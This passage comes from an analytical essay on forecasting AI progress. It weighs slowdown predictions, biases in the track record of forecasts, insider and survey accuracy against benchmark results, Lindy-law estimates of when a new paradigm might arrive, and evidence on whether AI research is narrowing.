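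His 2025 forecast about test-time compute was better. He said companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and code because they could generate large amounts of checked data there, and the speed-up has been clearest in those fields. But he thought test-time compute was "probably not enough to rescue" generative AI, and he described recent gains as mild. Capability scores kept rising on the steeper trend through 2025.

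Forecasters in November 2024 mostly treated a problem with pretraining as a problem with AI in general. AFP's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) described a "quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that breakthroughs might be slowing. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* found headlines suggesting a slowdown at four major news outlets on the day after OpenAI announced o3.

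Better forecasts were possible at the time. In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations accepted that pretraining gains might have levelled off but expected progress to continue through RL and longer reasoning. It compared AI to the car industry when combustion engines were improving slowly but the first hybrids and electric cars were reaching the market. The think tank didn't need inside information to make this forecast, because o1 was already public.

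In June 2026, the writer Ed Zitron's essay "AI Is Slowing Down" revived the slowdown claim, according to The Context's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* (2026). Five months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch AI's earlier trend.

Since 2022, it has been safer to bet against any particular method than against progress as a whole. For example, if ten candidates each have an independent 10% chance of success, nine will fail on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Real candidates are not independent, because many would fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would probably be lower. A poor record for individual candidates is therefore weak evidence against the belief that something will work.

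### Why the record is misleading

People remember successes better than failures. Suppose experts promote 20 methods and two succeed. If people later remember both successes but only six of the failures, methods will seem to succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%. The table above has this problem too, because it includes only methods that were famous enough to find again. In mid-2023 an outsider had no clear reason to prefer reasoning to tree search or synthetic data, though reasoning looks like the obvious choice now.

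Companies rarely publish their failures. DeepSeek has published a short account of some of its own, but OpenAI has never released a comparable list for o1. If five companies try the same idea and only the one that gets a good result publishes, the idea looks far more reliable than it is.

Published successes can also be mistaken. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a 2019 study in which researchers reproduced seven neural recommendation systems of the kind streaming services use. Six failed to beat much simpler, older algorithms once the researchers had tuned the old ones properly. New methods often look better partly because their inventors spend more time tuning them than the old ones.

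Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. The Listener quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that progress would get harder and that the next stage would need "deeper breakthroughs". No result in 2025 could have contradicted this, because he defined neither harder progress nor a deeper breakthrough. Pachocki's promise of "extremely significant" improvements in the medium term is vague in the same way.

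Safe forecasts can produce an impressive record. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Someone with no special insight who made 17 predictions, each 95% likely to come true, would expect to get about 16 right. One of Marcus's predictions was that AGI would not arrive that year, which most people already believed. It was still worth making because, as Marcus points out in *Review of past predictions*, Musk had forecast AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.

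davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 2,218 of Marcus's claims from 2022 to 2026. Even with a sample this large, simply counting claims gives one that chatbots still make mistakes the same weight as one that scaling is over. A fairer score would reward forecasters only for doing better than a simple prediction, such as that the existing trend will continue.

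### Do insiders forecast better?

In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to people inside AI companies. They gave several reasons:

- Private information gives insiders a lead of a few months at most, because many companies are close to the frontier and some publish their work.
- Technical expertise helps little with extrapolating trends, and business and social factors matter just as much.
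- Insiders have an incentive to say what suits their companies.
- Industry leaders have a poor record, as their long overoptimism about self-driving cars shows.

The first reason was wrong in the most important case, because OpenAI's staff had promising results from reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before the public saw o1. But the advice not to defer to executives was still reasonable, because outsiders could not tell which of them were relying on results like these and which were guessing.

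Narayanan and colleagues' own forecasts have held up well. They said it was premature to declare the end of larger models, and OpenAI's pretraining losses fell sharply in 2026. They expected quick gains from longer reasoning, and OpenAI announced o3 two days later. They also noticed that reasoning models were still poor agents. On CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of research papers using their code, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with o1-mini. They made another good forecast here, that training on tool use could fix this fairly easily and might allow agents to build complete apps.

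They were less successful in predicting that progress would become uneven and harder to forecast. Progress has been uneven, with the clearest acceleration in mathematics and programming, but the overall scores of reasoning models have followed a fairly straight line.

A survey of 421 people supports the view that extrapolating trends takes no inside knowledge. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

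| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

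The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, although they underestimated cybersecurity performance and their revenue forecasts were too low by almost a factor of two. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right in the long run.

These forecasters also knew about reasoning models, since o1 was already public. They showed that people can forecast the gains from a known method a year ahead, but not that people can forecast when an unknown method will arrive.

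### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) responds to people who conclude that AGI must be far away because they think language models can never become AGI. He argues that even if AI needs a new paradigm as important as the transformer, that paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

He relied on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a paradigm is *a* years old, the chance of a successor within *t* years is:

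*P* = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

To derive this, suppose the paradigm lasts *T* years in total and today is equally likely to be any moment in that period. The share of its life already passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within *t* years if *T* is at most *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of this is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), or *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of a successor within three years is 3/12, or 25%.

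The same formula gives a 50% chance that a successor takes more than nine years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27. The formula supports Alexander's conclusion that nobody should count on a long wait, but it does not support expecting a successor soon.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander listed several landmarks in the history of language models, and starting from each one gives a different result.

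| Landmark, with Alexander's date | Age in 2026 | Chance of a comparable advance within 3 years | Time until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 5% | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16% | 5.3 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 25% | 3 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 43% | 1.3 years |
| Test-time compute, 2024 | 2 years | 60% | 8 months |

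The right row is 2010 or earlier if deep learning itself is inadequate, but it could be 2024 if another advance the size of reasoning models would be enough to restore rapid progress. The dates themselves are also debatable. For example, if the language model paradigm began with GPT-3 in 2020, the chance within three years rises from 25% to 33%.

Past gaps between paradigms cannot show whether the formula works, because it would do equally well on all of them. The formula gives a 25% chance that a successor will arrive within a third of the paradigm's current age. In any completed gap, that prediction is correct only if made during the last quarter, so it comes true exactly a quarter of the time, whether the gap lasted four years or forty. The formula is well calibrated for someone who knows only the paradigm's age, but it cannot use any other evidence about whether a successor is close.

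The same formula follows from assuming that comparable advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that one arrived *a* years ago. This assumption also allows the forecast to use more than one past advance. If *n* advances have arrived so far, the first of them *S* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is 1 − (*S*/(*S* + *t*))^*n*. Counting deep learning and the transformer, the chance within three years is 29%. Adding the multi-layer perceptron reduces it to 14%, because of the 43-year gap that followed. Alexander's 25% is reasonable, but the true chance could easily be half that.

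His argument also assumes that one new paradigm would be enough. If AGI needs two advances as important as the transformer, the constant-rate version gives a 6% chance that both arrive within three years.

Alexander considered the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first. He replied that fields usually gain researchers as new ideas get harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems can now help, so he expects a successor sooner than the formula implies. This reply holds only if the added researchers explore directions that others are not already exploring.

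### Whether AI research is narrowing

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They concluded that each major breakthrough draws researchers towards the winning approach, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine into the next breakthrough.

They first measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention. Software picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's abstract. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each year's keywords, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient was roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

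They also followed 3.7 million researchers and found that 53.81% of 918,862 moves between fields ended in AI. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the study has only three fields (AI, systems and theory) and AI was already the largest for much of the later period. The other 46.19% of moves ended in systems or theory, so moves into AI exceeded moves out of it by at least 70,000 over 36 years. That is a real shift, but the percentage alone could also fit a fairly small one.

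This study also defines AI very broadly, including symbolic logic, robotics and evolutionary algorithms. A database researcher who started work on an alternative to language models would therefore count as moving into AI, and that move could make the search for the next method more diverse.

Lu and colleagues measured new ideas by counting nouns. They treated a noun as an established idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns rose and then fell after both AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom, and the transformer. The total number of active nouns rose to a higher peak after each breakthrough and later declined, more steeply after the transformer.

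New nouns are a poor measure of new technical ideas. Reasoning models were the most important new method of recent years, but "reasoning", "chain", "thought" and "reinforcement" were all old words. Counting phrases gave similar results, which shows that the pattern in the vocabulary is real but not that it measures invention.

The evidence that each cycle ends more sharply is weaker still. The fitted curve has six adjustable constants, and the period from AlexNet to the transformer has only about six yearly counts, so the curve could fit almost any pattern. A new noun is counted only once it has two years of data, and the papers end in 2025, so missing data could partly explain the apparent decline after large language models. The researchers say this last period is too short for a definite conclusion.

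Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that the study also cannot cover research that companies keep private. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI developed its reasoning models largely in secret. The narrowing of published research is a good reason to question Alexander's assumption that more researchers will bring the next paradigm sooner, but it is too weak to show that the wait will be longer.

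### Would progress resume where it stopped?

Alexander also argued that switching to a new paradigm would cause little delay. If scaling language models stopped working, he expected a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. Scaling would then continue "from wherever it left off", at about the same rate. If he is right, forecasters who expect language models to fail can still extrapolate the current trend.

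This is most plausible for a method that builds on existing models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, for example, RL from scratch produced no meaningful improvement in mathematics with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Reasoning training therefore built on what pretraining had already achieved, and might not have worked much earlier.

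A method that replaces language models would not have that advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index stands at 170 and has been rising 14 points a year when progress stops. Six months later, companies find a new method that also raises scores by 14 points a year. If it builds on existing models, the index reaches 205 three years after the stop, compared with 212 on the old trend. If the new method has to start at 140, it reaches only 175 by then, five points above the old record.

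Alexander answers that a replacement could catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. This is a good point about compute, but a world model for robots, for example, also needs recordings of physical actions, which a company cannot get by reallocating chips.

Past interruptions have varied widely in length. There was no delay before reasoning models arrived, because OpenAI released o1 before the press reported problems with pretraining, and progress then sped up. OpenAI's pretraining took nearly three years to start improving quickly again. The longest interruption followed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 mathematical critique of simple neural networks, after which enthusiasm for the approach cooled for more than a decade, as Marcus recounts in Nautilus.

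Companies today have far more money and more techniques to try than researchers had in 1969, so another decade-long gap seems unlikely. A gap of only a few months is still an optimistic estimate unless the new method can use the models that companies already have. For the next year or so, the current trend is probably the best forecast. Over longer periods, forecasters should allow for an interruption of a few years, even if they think uninterrupted progress is more likely.
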